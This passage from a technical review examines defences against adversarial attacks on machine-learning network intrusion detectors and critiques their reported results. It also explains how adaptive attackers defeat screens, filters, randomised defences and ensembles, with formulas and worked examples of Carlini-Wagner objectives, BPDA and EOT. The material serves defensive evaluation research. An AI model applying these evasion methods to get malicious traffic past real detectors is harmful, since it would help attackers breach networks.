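Simpler attacks can also work where features are less regular than pixels. In *MalProtect* (2023), an attack that picked features at random evaded malware detectors with earlier stateful defences more than 60% of the time in most cases. Against the paper's own defence, also called MalProtect, the same attack succeeded about 18% of the time at most.

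## Staged pipelines that screen inputs before the final decision

A staged pipeline passes each flow through successive checks, any of which can decide the outcome early. One check is usually a screen that estimates whether someone has altered the flow to deceive the detector. An ensemble already produces evidence for this screen, because an adversarial example aimed at one model may not fool the others, and their predictions then disagree. Ordinary voting discards this disagreement, but AMDS, the multi-stage defence by Olukola and Rahimi, combines it with two other warning signs.

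### How AMDS processes a flow

AMDS has six models: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, logistic regression and a small neural network. Olukola and Rahimi trained them on 50,000 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with 77 features and seven classes (benign and six kinds of attack). Let $p_k^{(c)}$ be the probability that model $k$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar{p}^{(c)}$ the average over the models. The three signals are

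$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} \bar{p}^{(c)} \log \bar{p}^{(c)}, \qquad D(x) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{c} \text{Var}_k\big(p_k^{(c)}\big), \qquad A(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the averaged probabilities are spread over several classes. The disagreement $D$ is high when the models give different probabilities to the same class. The anomaly signal $A$ is the flow's Mahalanobis distance from the average benign flow $\mu$, computed with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of benign traffic to account for how features vary together. For example, if packet and byte counts normally rise together, a flow with many packets and few bytes gets a large distance, even if neither number is unusual alone.

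In an invented example, an attacker has altered a malicious flow. The six models assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30 to "benign" and the rest to "denial of service". A simple majority vote would let the flow pass.

AMDS first checks whether the flow qualifies for a fast path, which requires an average probability above 0.85 for some class and a disagreement below 0.15. A flow on the fast path keeps the majority label and gets no suspicion score. The example flow's highest average is 0.70, so it goes on to screening.

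The screen rescales each signal to between 0 and 1, then sums them using weights that depend on the suspected type of attack. If the rescaled anomaly signal is above 0.5, AMDS treats the attack as a "distribution shift", which changes the general statistics of a flow. Otherwise it treats the attack as gradient-based, a category that includes Carlini-Wagner.

| Weights | Entropy | Disagreement | Anomaly |
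|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.163 | 0.333 | 0.504 |
| Gradient-based attacks | 0.294 | 0.452 | 0.253 |
| Distribution-shift attacks | 0.443 | 0.187 | 0.370 |

Suppose the rescaled signals for the example flow are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The anomaly signal is below 0.5, so AMDS applies the gradient weights and gets a suspicion score of 0.39. It also computes a score with the generic weights, but in the published algorithm that score has no effect on the result.

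If 0.39 exceeds the detection threshold, AMDS flags the flow as adversarial and takes a new vote. Each model's weight is now proportional to the cube of its accuracy on the suspected kind of attack. Suppose the two models that lean towards "denial of service" are right on 90% of gradient attacks and the other four on 50%. Each of the two then counts 5.8 times as much as each of the four. The weighted probability of "benign" falls to 0.48, and the label changes to "denial of service". (When the anomaly signal is within 0.09 of the 0.5 cut-off, AMDS mixes these weights half and half with equal ones.)

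In the tests, 76.5% of flows took the fast path, and only 9% reached the reweighted vote. The fast path's limit on disagreement has no effect because the limit is 0.15 and disagreement, $D$, can't get that high. Even when each of the six models assigns all its probability to a different class, $D$ is about 0.12, or 0.14 with the sample formula for variance. Whether a flow takes the fast path therefore depends only on the average probability. Olukola and Rahimi added the fast path to save computation, but the extra routing work reduced throughput from 6,172 to 4,989 flows per second.

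### Gains and losses by attack

Olukola and Rahimi compared AMDS with a plain vote of the same six models and with an ensemble retrained on PGD examples. Five of the seven attacks were gradient-based, including SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries. The other two did not use the model. "Injection" added random noise to every feature, with a standard deviation 0.05 times that of the feature, and "Morphing" added a constant equal to 0.05 times the feature's standard deviation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

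| Attack | Plain vote | Adversarially trained ensemble | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.9 | 95.3 | 94.7 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 95.9 | 96.5 | 94.2 |
| PGD, L2 | 82.6 | 84.1 | 79.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.6 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| SPSA | 95.7 | 91.4 | 95.0 |
| Injection | 54.5 | 53.4 | 83.8 |
| Morphing | 49.1 | 48.9 | 55.2 |
| Average | 80.9 | 80.3 | 84.8 |

AMDS beats the adversarially trained ensemble by 4.5 percentage points on average, with 4.3 of those points coming from Injection alone. Under Carlini-Wagner, AMDS is one point worse than either alternative, and over all five gradient attacks it averages 91.0%, against 92.0% for adversarial training. AMDS therefore mostly improves tolerance of random noise, which is not optimised to evade detection.

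The gradient attacks also look weak. Carlini-Wagner lowered the plain vote's accuracy by less than six points from 98.3% on clean flows. Olukola and Rahimi describe L2 PGD as the weak attack in the set, with a success rate of 16.6%, yet it did more damage to the plain vote than any other gradient attack. Both versions of PGD had a budget of 0.02. A change with an L2 length of at most 0.02 changes each feature by at most 0.02, so L-infinity PGD could make every change that L2 PGD could, and many more. It should have done at least as much damage to the same model.

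AMDS had a clean accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 99.3% for the adversarially trained ensemble. The clean test flows all appear to be benign. If so, the false-alarm rates would be 3.7% and 0.7%, and AMDS would raise about five times as many false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The category-specific weights, the attack-specific weights and the reweighted vote seem to work only in combination. Removing any one of them lowered average accuracy from 84.9% to between 81.1% and 81.4%, close to that of the plain vote.

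On UNSW-NB15, AMDS brought no gain, with 52.7% accuracy against 52.9% for the plain vote. Olukola and Rahimi attribute this to the 190 features in their version of that dataset. If every feature can change by $\epsilon$, the largest possible L2 change grows with the square root of the number of features, so it is $\sqrt{190/77} \approx 1.57$ times as large as on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which has 77. They argue that the attacks overwhelmed the models and left little that the pipeline could use. But when they halved $\epsilon$ to 0.01, the plain vote's accuracy fell slightly, to 51.5%, so the size of the change cannot be the main reason. At that setting, AMDS gained half a point.

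### A high AUC and a low detection rate

The best-looking result for AMDS is an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.942, with 0.945 for Carlini-Wagner. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial flow gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

However, an operator has to pick one threshold, and Olukola and Rahimi tuned theirs to flag 10% of clean flows. At that threshold, AMDS flagged 2.4% of FGSM examples, 1.8% of L-infinity PGD examples and 14.0% of L2 PGD examples. Flagging 10% of all flows at random would have caught more of the FGSM and L-infinity PGD examples.

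These detection rates do not fit the reported AUCs. The curve in question plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. If it passes through a detection rate of 2.4% at 10% false positives, the largest possible area under it is

$$0.10 \times 0.024 + 0.90 \times 1 \approx 0.90$$

The reported AUC for FGSM is 0.943, and the fast path may explain why this does not match the detection rate. The AUC may be computed from suspicion scores for all flows, while the detection rate counts every flow on the fast path as clean. If so, the AUC measures the performance of a screen that most traffic never reaches.

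The AUCs are also hard to reconcile. Olukola and Rahimi first searched for the weights that gave the highest AUC on each attack separately, and reached 0.748 on Carlini-Wagner. The gradient weights are an average of such weights, so they should do no better on any single attack. Yet the two-stage screen that uses them reached 0.945. The screen switches to other weights when the anomaly signal is high, but that seems unlikely to produce so large a gain.

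*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends computing the AUC only up to false-positive rates that an operator could handle. By that standard, most of the area that makes up an AUC such as 0.942 is irrelevant, because it lies at false-positive rates above 10%.

### Why 10% false positives is too many

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 benign flows and 1,000 malicious ones, and a screen catches 90% of the malicious flows while flagging 10% of the benign ones. It raises 900 true alarms and 100,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

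$$\frac{900}{900 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

An analyst would have to check about 112 alarms to find one attack. In the table, the traffic and the 90% detection rate stay the same and only the false-positive rate changes.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

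Catching more malicious flows hardly helps, because with a 10% false positive rate, even a screen that caught all 1,000 would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0%.

The argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which imagined a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention to the alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100.

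A screen that looks only for adversarial examples would have a higher share of false alarms, because few attackers use optimisation to compute their changes. If 10 of the 1,000 malicious flows were adversarial, the same screen would raise roughly 100,000 alarms, nine of them for adversarial flows. It could still be useful if a flag only triggered a further automatic check, as in AMDS, but its value would then depend on what that check adds. In AMDS the check is a reweighted vote, which did not improve accuracy on gradient attacks.

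### The adaptive test of AMDS

Olukola and Rahimi went further than most studies of intrusion detectors by testing two adaptive attacks that assume full knowledge of the AMDS architecture. Both were designed to keep a flow misclassified while lowering its suspicion score. The simpler attack started from what they call benign samples and searched in random directions. The improved attack started from FGSM examples and used approximate gradients.

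| | Simpler adaptive attack | Improved adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plain vote | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy of AMDS | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Reported attack success rate | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Share of examples AMDS flagged | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Reduction in suspicion score | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The reported success rates are exactly the error rates of the undefended vote (100 − 97.9 = 2.1% and 100 − 95.8 = 4.2%). AMDS itself made more errors, 3.9% and 5.6%. By either measure, the attacks barely worked, even with no defence in place. The simpler attack added almost nothing to AMDS's errors, since AMDS already misclassified 3.7% of clean flows. The improved attack caused fewer errors in the undefended vote than the ordinary FGSM examples it started from, which the vote misclassified 4.9% of the time in the same test.

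Neither attack lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the three signals conflict, so an attacker cannot reduce them all and keep the flow misclassified. It is at least as likely that the attacks failed to find lower-scoring flows that exist. The anomaly signal is easy to lower, since moving a flow 1% of the way towards the benign mean $\mu$ reduces its Mahalanobis distance by exactly 1%. Entropy and disagreement could rise in response, but a working attack should still find some flows where the total falls. On image classifiers, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found that an attacker who included the Mahalanobis distance in the objective could evade a screen that had caught every example from an attacker unaware of the screen.

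An attacker might also avoid the suspicion score by making the ensemble confident enough for the fast path. If the attacker treats the logarithms of the averaged probabilities as logits, a Carlini-Wagner margin of $\kappa = 3.6$ guarantees an average above 0.85 for "benign" when there are seven classes. Because four of the six models are tree-based, the attacker would need queries or transfer to reach that margin. The published Carlini-Wagner test used only $\kappa = 0$. The attacked model is least certain about the minimal examples this setting produces, so entropy and disagreement have the best chance of exposing them.

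The success criterion for the simpler attack is also unclear. If "benign samples" means harmless traffic rather than unaltered flows, a misclassified flow is a false alarm, which does not help an attacker evade detection.

Olukola and Rahimi write that testing two variants does not formally guarantee robustness, and that a more sophisticated attacker might find strategies they did not explore. They also note that AMDS needs adversarial examples to learn its weights, so its performance against unfamiliar kinds of attack is an open question.

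### Screens trained to recognise adversarial flows

The dependence on familiar attacks is clearest in *TAD* (Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that tested it directly. *TAD* trained neural networks to separate altered flows from unaltered ones. These screens leave the intrusion detector unchanged, so an operator could add them to a system already in use. Each screen starts as a copy of part of the detector, with two new layers on top, and is then trained on both altered and unaltered flows. On FGSM examples from NSL-KDD, screens whose copied layers could adapt scored about 97%, against 84% for those whose copied layers were frozen.

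The screens were tested in two layouts. In the serial layout, three screens use the outputs of successively deeper layers of one network. Their results were nearly identical, so combining them brought almost no improvement. In the parallel layout, the detector splits the features into groups, with a separate network and screen for each group. The results of these screens varied widely. Some caught nearly every altered flow of a given kind, while one on NSL-KDD classified almost everything as clean, probably because the attacks rarely changed the features it used.

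Majority voting suits such a group badly, since a few screens that see the change can lose to many that do not. Debicha and colleagues got better results from the Dempster-Shafer rule, which combines degrees of belief. When each screen divides its belief between just two answers, the rule multiplies the probabilities for each answer and rescales the products. If three screens put the probability of manipulation at 0.99, 0.45 and 0.45, a majority calls the flow clean, but the rule gives

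$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.45 \times 0.45}{0.99 \times 0.45 \times 0.45 + 0.01 \times 0.55 \times 0.55} \approx 0.985$$

The table shows how well the combined parallel screens recognised Carlini-Wagner examples after training on different attacks.

| Attack used in training | NSL-KDD | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.99% | 51.11% |
| PGD | 51.07% | 51.29% |
| DeepFool | 52.69% | 75.43% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.12% | 96.41% |
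| All four | 88.93% | 88.38% |

Debicha and colleagues call these figures detection rates, but half of each test set is unaltered flows, so a screen that labels every flow clean scores 50%. If the screens trained on FGSM raised no false alarms, their score of 50.99% means they caught about 2% of the Carlini-Wagner examples. By the same calculation, the screens trained on Carlini-Wagner caught at least 86%. A screen trained only on fast, simple attacks therefore gives almost no protection against Carlini-Wagner.

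The reverse depended on the dataset. Training on Carlini-Wagner gave 99.35% on FGSM examples from CIC-IDS2017 but only 61.36% on those from NSL-KDD.

Debicha and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which flagged flows on which an ordinary detector and an adversarially trained one disagreed. With FGSM as the training attack, this method generalised better to Carlini-Wagner examples from CIC-IDS2017, scoring 70.62% compared with 51.11% for the dedicated screens. Its average over all training and test attacks was lower, at 74% compared with 89%.

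In these experiments, the attacker knew everything about the detector but nothing about the screens. Debicha and colleagues justify this by arguing that a standard detector is easier to guess than a defence, since there is no consensus on which defence to use. Even so, the result for unfamiliar attacks suggests a weakness in screens generally, because an attacker can use an attack missing from a screen's training data without knowing anything about the screen.

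*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) reports that a screen caught most of the altered traffic from a new transfer attack on networks of internet-connected devices. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports precision and recall of at least 0.99 for two screens against attacks such as a masked version of FGSM. Both designs target a particular kind of attack, so neither result shows how the screens would handle Carlini-Wagner.

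### A second opinion for flows that pass

A pipeline can also re-examine only the flows that the first detector labels benign. Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used a stacked ensemble of seven models as the first layer. A flow that the ensemble labels malicious raises an alarm immediately. An autoencoder trained only on benign traffic then reconstructs each remaining flow and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is too large.

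This second layer can add alarms but not remove them. Soltani and colleagues set its threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on validation data. If that data was benign, the autoencoder flags about 5% of ordinary flows, on top of the first layer's false alarms.

Soltani and colleagues tested two attacks, FGSM and a generative adversarial network that learns to produce malicious flows resembling benign ones. They did not test Carlini-Wagner or an adaptive attack. The table compares F1 scores for the full defence, which includes adversarial training on both attacks, with those for a single nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier labels a flow by the most similar flows in its training data, which contained no adversarial examples.

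| Test data | Full defence, NSL-KDD | Nearest neighbour, NSL-KDD | Full defence, UNSW-NB15 | Nearest neighbour, UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.2 | 77.1 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| Generated flows | 77.2 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| FGSM | 89.2 | 83.6 | 78.1 | 83.0 |

The defence had the best F1 score of all the models on NSL-KDD, but on UNSW-NB15 the nearest-neighbour model beat it in every condition. Three other single models also beat it on unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic.

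The detection rates look far better, and most of the improvement came from adversarial training, with little from the autoencoder. On UNSW-NB15, the stacked ensemble alone detected 86.05% of malicious flows. Adding the autoencoder raised this to 86.23%, adding adversarial training instead raised it to 99.78%, and adding both raised it to 99.97%. On NSL-KDD, adversarial training added about 18 percentage points to the stacked ensemble's detection rate, while the autoencoder added 5.4 points without adversarial training and 2.7 with it.

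Soltani and colleagues also report an accuracy of 77.71% on unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic. If the 99.97% describes the same traffic, as their conclusion indicates, nearly all the errors must be false alarms, which would make up more than a fifth of the test set.

### Screening, smoothing and voting in sequence

*SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) describes a pipeline, IDS-Anta++, that first screens flows with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a flow as anomalous if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The pipeline labels anomalous flows malicious without further checks. It passes the others through a median filter, which replaces each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours in the feature list. Six models then vote on these flows.

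On flow records, this kind of smoothing can erase legitimate values. If three neighbouring values are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.10, the filter changes the 0.90 to 0.10 whether it came from an attacker or from a long legitimate connection.

Zaman and Shahzad tested FGSM computed on the neural network and ZOO computed on the random forest. They did not test Carlini-Wagner, and they left attacks designed for the whole pipeline to future work. On CIC-IDS2017 under attack, the pipeline was 84.5% accurate, compared with 72.0% for the undefended neural network. This is a gain of 12.5 percentage points, or a relative increase of 17.4%, which they misreport as 17.4 percentage points.

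An undefended support vector machine, another standard classifier, scored 86.5% in the same test. This score means little, because the model's reported weighted precision ($0.865^2 = 0.748$) and weighted F1 score (0.802) match those of a model that gives every flow the label of the largest class, if that class contains 86.5% of the flows.

The same check gives a more troubling result for IDS-Anta++. Its reported precision (0.7458) and F1 score (0.7923) match, to four decimal places, those of a pipeline that classified 84.5% of the flows correctly, all in the largest class, and misclassified every other flow. If the labels were simply "benign" and "malicious", IDS-Anta++ either missed every attack or raised an alarm for every benign flow. Plain voting by the models, without the isolation forest and the filter, had lower accuracy (83.0%) but higher precision (0.7623), so it must have classified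 at least some of the smaller class correctly.

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, IDS-Anta++ scored 89.5%, while several undefended models scored 94.0%. Zaman and Shahzad attribute this mainly to the isolation forest flagging legitimate traffic, which they accept in exchange for missing fewer attacks. They give no false-positive rate, and their results on clean data cover the individual models and an older selection method but not the three-layer pipeline. The study therefore doesn't show how many false alarms the pipeline would raise on ordinary traffic.

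## How attackers who know the defence defeat it

An attacker who knows how a layered defence works can treat all its stages as one function and search for a change that gets a malicious flow past all of them. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from image classifiers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

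### One loss for the classifier and its screens

Suppose several screens guard a classifier, and $D_j(x)$ is positive when screen $j$ flags the input $x$. The attacker can extend the Carlini-Wagner objective to cover all of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\Big(f(x+\delta) + \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x+\delta),\,0\big)\Big)$$

As before, $f$ measures how far the classifier is from choosing the label the attacker wants. Each new term falls to zero once its screen accepts the input.

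In the two-feature example, suppose a screen flags every flow with $b$ below 0.25, because benign traffic on that network rarely has values that low. The minimal adversarial example at (0.384, 0.212) evades the detector, but the screen catches it. An attacker who includes the screen in the objective ends at (0.333, 0.25), which evades both. This point requires a change of length 0.366, less than 2% longer than the original 0.36.

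Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, ran this kind of attack on ten detection methods from seven papers. Where the screen was a separate network, they merged it with the classifier into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & i \le N \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

If the highest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the highest logit in $G$ exactly when the screen flags the input. The Carlini-Wagner attack can then run on $G$ without modification. Carlini and Wagner kept $G$ mostly linear so that a single value of $c$ could work throughout the search.

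The table gives the average L2 change that the attack needed, with and without each screen. It succeeded at least 98% of the time.

| Screen | Images | Without screen | With screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Colour photographs | 0.169 | 0.227 |
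| Test of how typical the last hidden layer's values are | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Test of whether the prediction survives random changes to the network | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first two screens had caught at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner examples when the attacker did not know about them. The third caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of Carlini-Wagner examples, with 28% false positives. The fourth was useless on colour photographs, where it rated 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical than the original images.

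Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knows the defence method but not the trained model. They split the training data in half, trained a defended model on each half, and used only one model to build attacks on the other. Against the extra-class defence, 98% of these attacks succeeded, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended pair.

Some screens look for statistical peculiarities of known attacks. Minimal Carlini-Wagner examples are unusually close to the decision boundary, while PGD examples are unusually far past it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, avoided both extremes by copying the logits of an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class:

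$$\min_{x'}\ \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

If an attacker matches the logits of a normal input, any statistic that a screen computes from the logits alone also looks normal. One screen that checks how the logits respond to random noise had a reported detection rate of 71.4%. Matching the logits lowered the rate to 17%, and matching them on average over the noise lowered it to zero. The same approach could work against AMDS, because its entropy and disagreement signals depend only on its six models' probabilities. An attacker would have to match the probabilities of a benign flow on all six models, including the tree-based ones.

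Combining several screens does not necessarily make evasion much harder. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three of the screens above and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The average change needed on colour photographs rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. Examples that evaded the two screens based on separate networks also evaded the third screen 96% and 92% of the time, respectively. Only about a fifth of the examples that evaded the third screen transferred to the other two.

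### Getting through cleaning and rounding

Many cleaning steps are smooth functions, so the attacker can compute gradients through them. One of the ten methods in Carlini and Wagner's study blurred each image by averaging neighbouring pixels. Blurring stopped 80% of minimal adversarial examples computed without it. High-confidence examples, made by raising $\kappa$, still worked, but they needed a change three times as large. When Carlini and Wagner included the blur in the function they attacked, the average change did not increase. A test that only raises $\kappa$ can therefore overstate the protection the filter gives, because an attacker who knows the filter can succeed with a smaller change.

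Rounding is different, because the output stays constant and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such steps. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. A filter $g$ that returns something close to its input can be replaced by no filter at all:

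$$\nabla_x\, Z(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u\, Z(u)\,\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Suppose a filter rounds both features of the example flow to the nearest quarter. The flow at (0.6, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 0.5) and scores 1.5. The true gradient is zero, but the stand-in gives (3, 4), the gradient of the detector without the filter. By moving the flow against this gradient, the attacker evades the combined system after a distance of just over 0.375. The attacker can also evade it with a smaller change, of length 0.26, by lowering both features to just under 0.375. The filter then rounds them to (0.25, 0.25), which scores −0.25. Without the filter, the attacker needed a change of length 0.36, so rounding makes evasion easier for this flow.

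He et al. attacked feature squeezing on images of digits. They ran the optimiser on the network without rounding, rather than using BPDA, and checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the network. They restarted from several random points and found adversarial examples for at least 99% of images at every level of precision.

| Bits per pixel | Average L2 change |
|---|---|
| 8 (no squeezing) | 1.38 |
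| 5 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 3.86 |

Rounding inputs to five bits, the setting that Nguyen and colleagues used on network flows, increased the change an attack needed by only 4%. Rounding to one bit nearly tripled it, but images of digits are almost black and white already, and a flow record rounded to one bit would lose most of its information. Median smoothing did not help, and with the largest filter the necessary change fell to 0.612, less than half of what an attack needed without the filter.

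The designers of feature squeezing also used it as a screen, flagging an image when the network's predictions for the original and squeezed versions differ too much. He et al. evaded this screen on every image as well. The change they made to digits was 23% larger than the change that fooled one-bit rounding alone, but for colour photographs it was smaller (0.601 versus 0.945). Evading the full screen should be at least about as hard as fooling the rounded network, so their attack on rounding probably did not find the smallest change that would work.

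Other filters rebuild the input through a long internal optimisation, and gradients through so many steps can vanish or explode. An attacker can use BPDA to avoid differentiating through these steps, or can search only among inputs that the filter $g$ leaves unchanged. The second method sets $x = h(z)$, where $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and optimises $z$. It can fail if the filter is imperfect. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried it on Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial inputs that a perfect version of the filter would leave unchanged, but the real filter altered them. They then used BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

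### Averaging over randomness

A defence that adds random noise or changes its input at random gives a different gradient on every run. An attacker who follows a single sample may move in a useless direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws $t_i$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

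The attacker needs to know how the defence draws its random values, but not which values it will draw. If a filter is both random and hard to differentiate, the attacker can combine expectation over transformation (EOT) with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). An attack on the diffusion filter that Merzouk and colleagues tested for intrusion detection would probably need both.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these techniques on nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack for some of these defences.

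| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (replaces each pixel with a row of zeros and ones) | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random cutting and rebuilding of the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more probable ones) | 46% | 9% |

The paper proposing the resizing defence had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Plain adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, kept 47% accuracy. Adding thermometer encoding lowered that accuracy because the training then used a weaker attack designed for the encoded inputs.

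Randomness sometimes gives real protection. The last screen in the table of detection methods switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the prediction is stable. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it through the merged function $G$, and the screen still caught 60% of their examples. They then replaced the loss with a sum of margin losses over many randomly reduced networks, and 98% succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have badly overestimated the defence. Still, on colour photographs the change to the image had to be five times as large as without the screen, the largest relative increase among the ten methods. An example that fools many random versions of a network is about as hard to find as one that transfers to an unknown network.

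### Attacking votes

The "specialists + 1" ensemble has one general classifier and many specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. To attack it, He and colleagues minimised the sum of the losses of all the members that could choose the target label. The ensemble voted unanimously for a wrong label on every digit they tried. The average change to a digit was 81% larger than for a single network, but a person could still read the altered digits easily.

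Tramèr and colleagues attacked three more ensembles on colour photographs:

- One assigns each class a binary code and trains a separate network for each bit. Its reported accuracy was 57%, partly because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing those operations, switching to the Carlini-Wagner margin loss and repeating the attack from several starting points cut accuracy to below 5%.
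- EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks that store numbers with different precision. Averaging the three networks' probabilities and running 100 steps of PGD cut accuracy to 1.5%. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% for a perturbation budget three times as large.
- ADP, the diversity training method described earlier, had a reported accuracy of 48% at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Tripling PGD's step size alone reduced this to 26%. With 250 steps instead of 10 it fell to 10%, and repeating the attack three times brought it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves back along the decision boundary, brought it to zero.

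The attack on ADP combined existing ideas and succeeded because it used enough computation and a second attack method. Intrusion-detection studies that run the Carlini-Wagner attack for only a few iterations also test their defences with too little computation.

Ensemble everything everywhere, a newer ensemble proposed in 2024, briefly looked more promising. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of one network. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents one or two overconfident layers from determining the outcome. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers, and uses the third-highest remaining score for each class.

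Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that CrossMax also disrupts the gradient. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, computed adversarial examples on that version, and transferred them to the real defence. The table shows the defence's accuracy on 100 test images as they made further improvements to the attack.

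| Attack | Ten classes | One hundred classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding averages over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack evaluation in the first version of the paper also had a bug, which let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size. One of the defence's designers found it. The corrected attack saves its adversarial examples to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original defence. An intrusion-detection study could do the same and have the second program also check that no feature has changed more than the rules allow.

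### Why the designers' own adaptive tests fell short

Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined, using only known techniques. The designers of most of these defences had already tested them against adaptive attacks, but had often reused an attack built for another defence, run the attack for too few steps or chosen a poor loss function.

An attack's loss can be a poor guide to success even if the optimiser minimises it perfectly. In one defence, a classifier picks a class, and a screen trained for that class decides whether to accept the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the highest acceptance score among the wrong classes' screens. But only the predicted class's screen affects acceptance, so the attack could use its limited budget on the wrong screen. Tramèr and colleagues chose one target class at a time, fooled the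 classifier into choosing it, and then raised only that class's score. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The accuracy of a version that classifies with the screens alone fell less, from 55% to 37%, so some of its robustness was real.

Complicated losses cause a different problem because they are hard to minimise. One screen accepts an image only if the prediction is stable under noise and the image is close enough to a decision boundary. Its designers attacked it by minimising a sum of four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and searched along the straight line back to the original image for a point that met both conditions. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on colour photographs to zero, and the screen detected none of the adversarial images.

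Using a weak attack to generate training examples can also undermine adversarial training. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers trained it on adversarial examples from an attack that used BPDA but didn't average over the random deletions. An attack that averaged over 40 deletions cut its accuracy from 50% to 32%. The same kind of network scores over 40% with adversarial training alone. Two-phase defences for intrusion detectors face the same risk if they train on attacks that fail to find the defended model's worst errors.

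Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a fixed test for future defences. For any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still easy to fool in another way.

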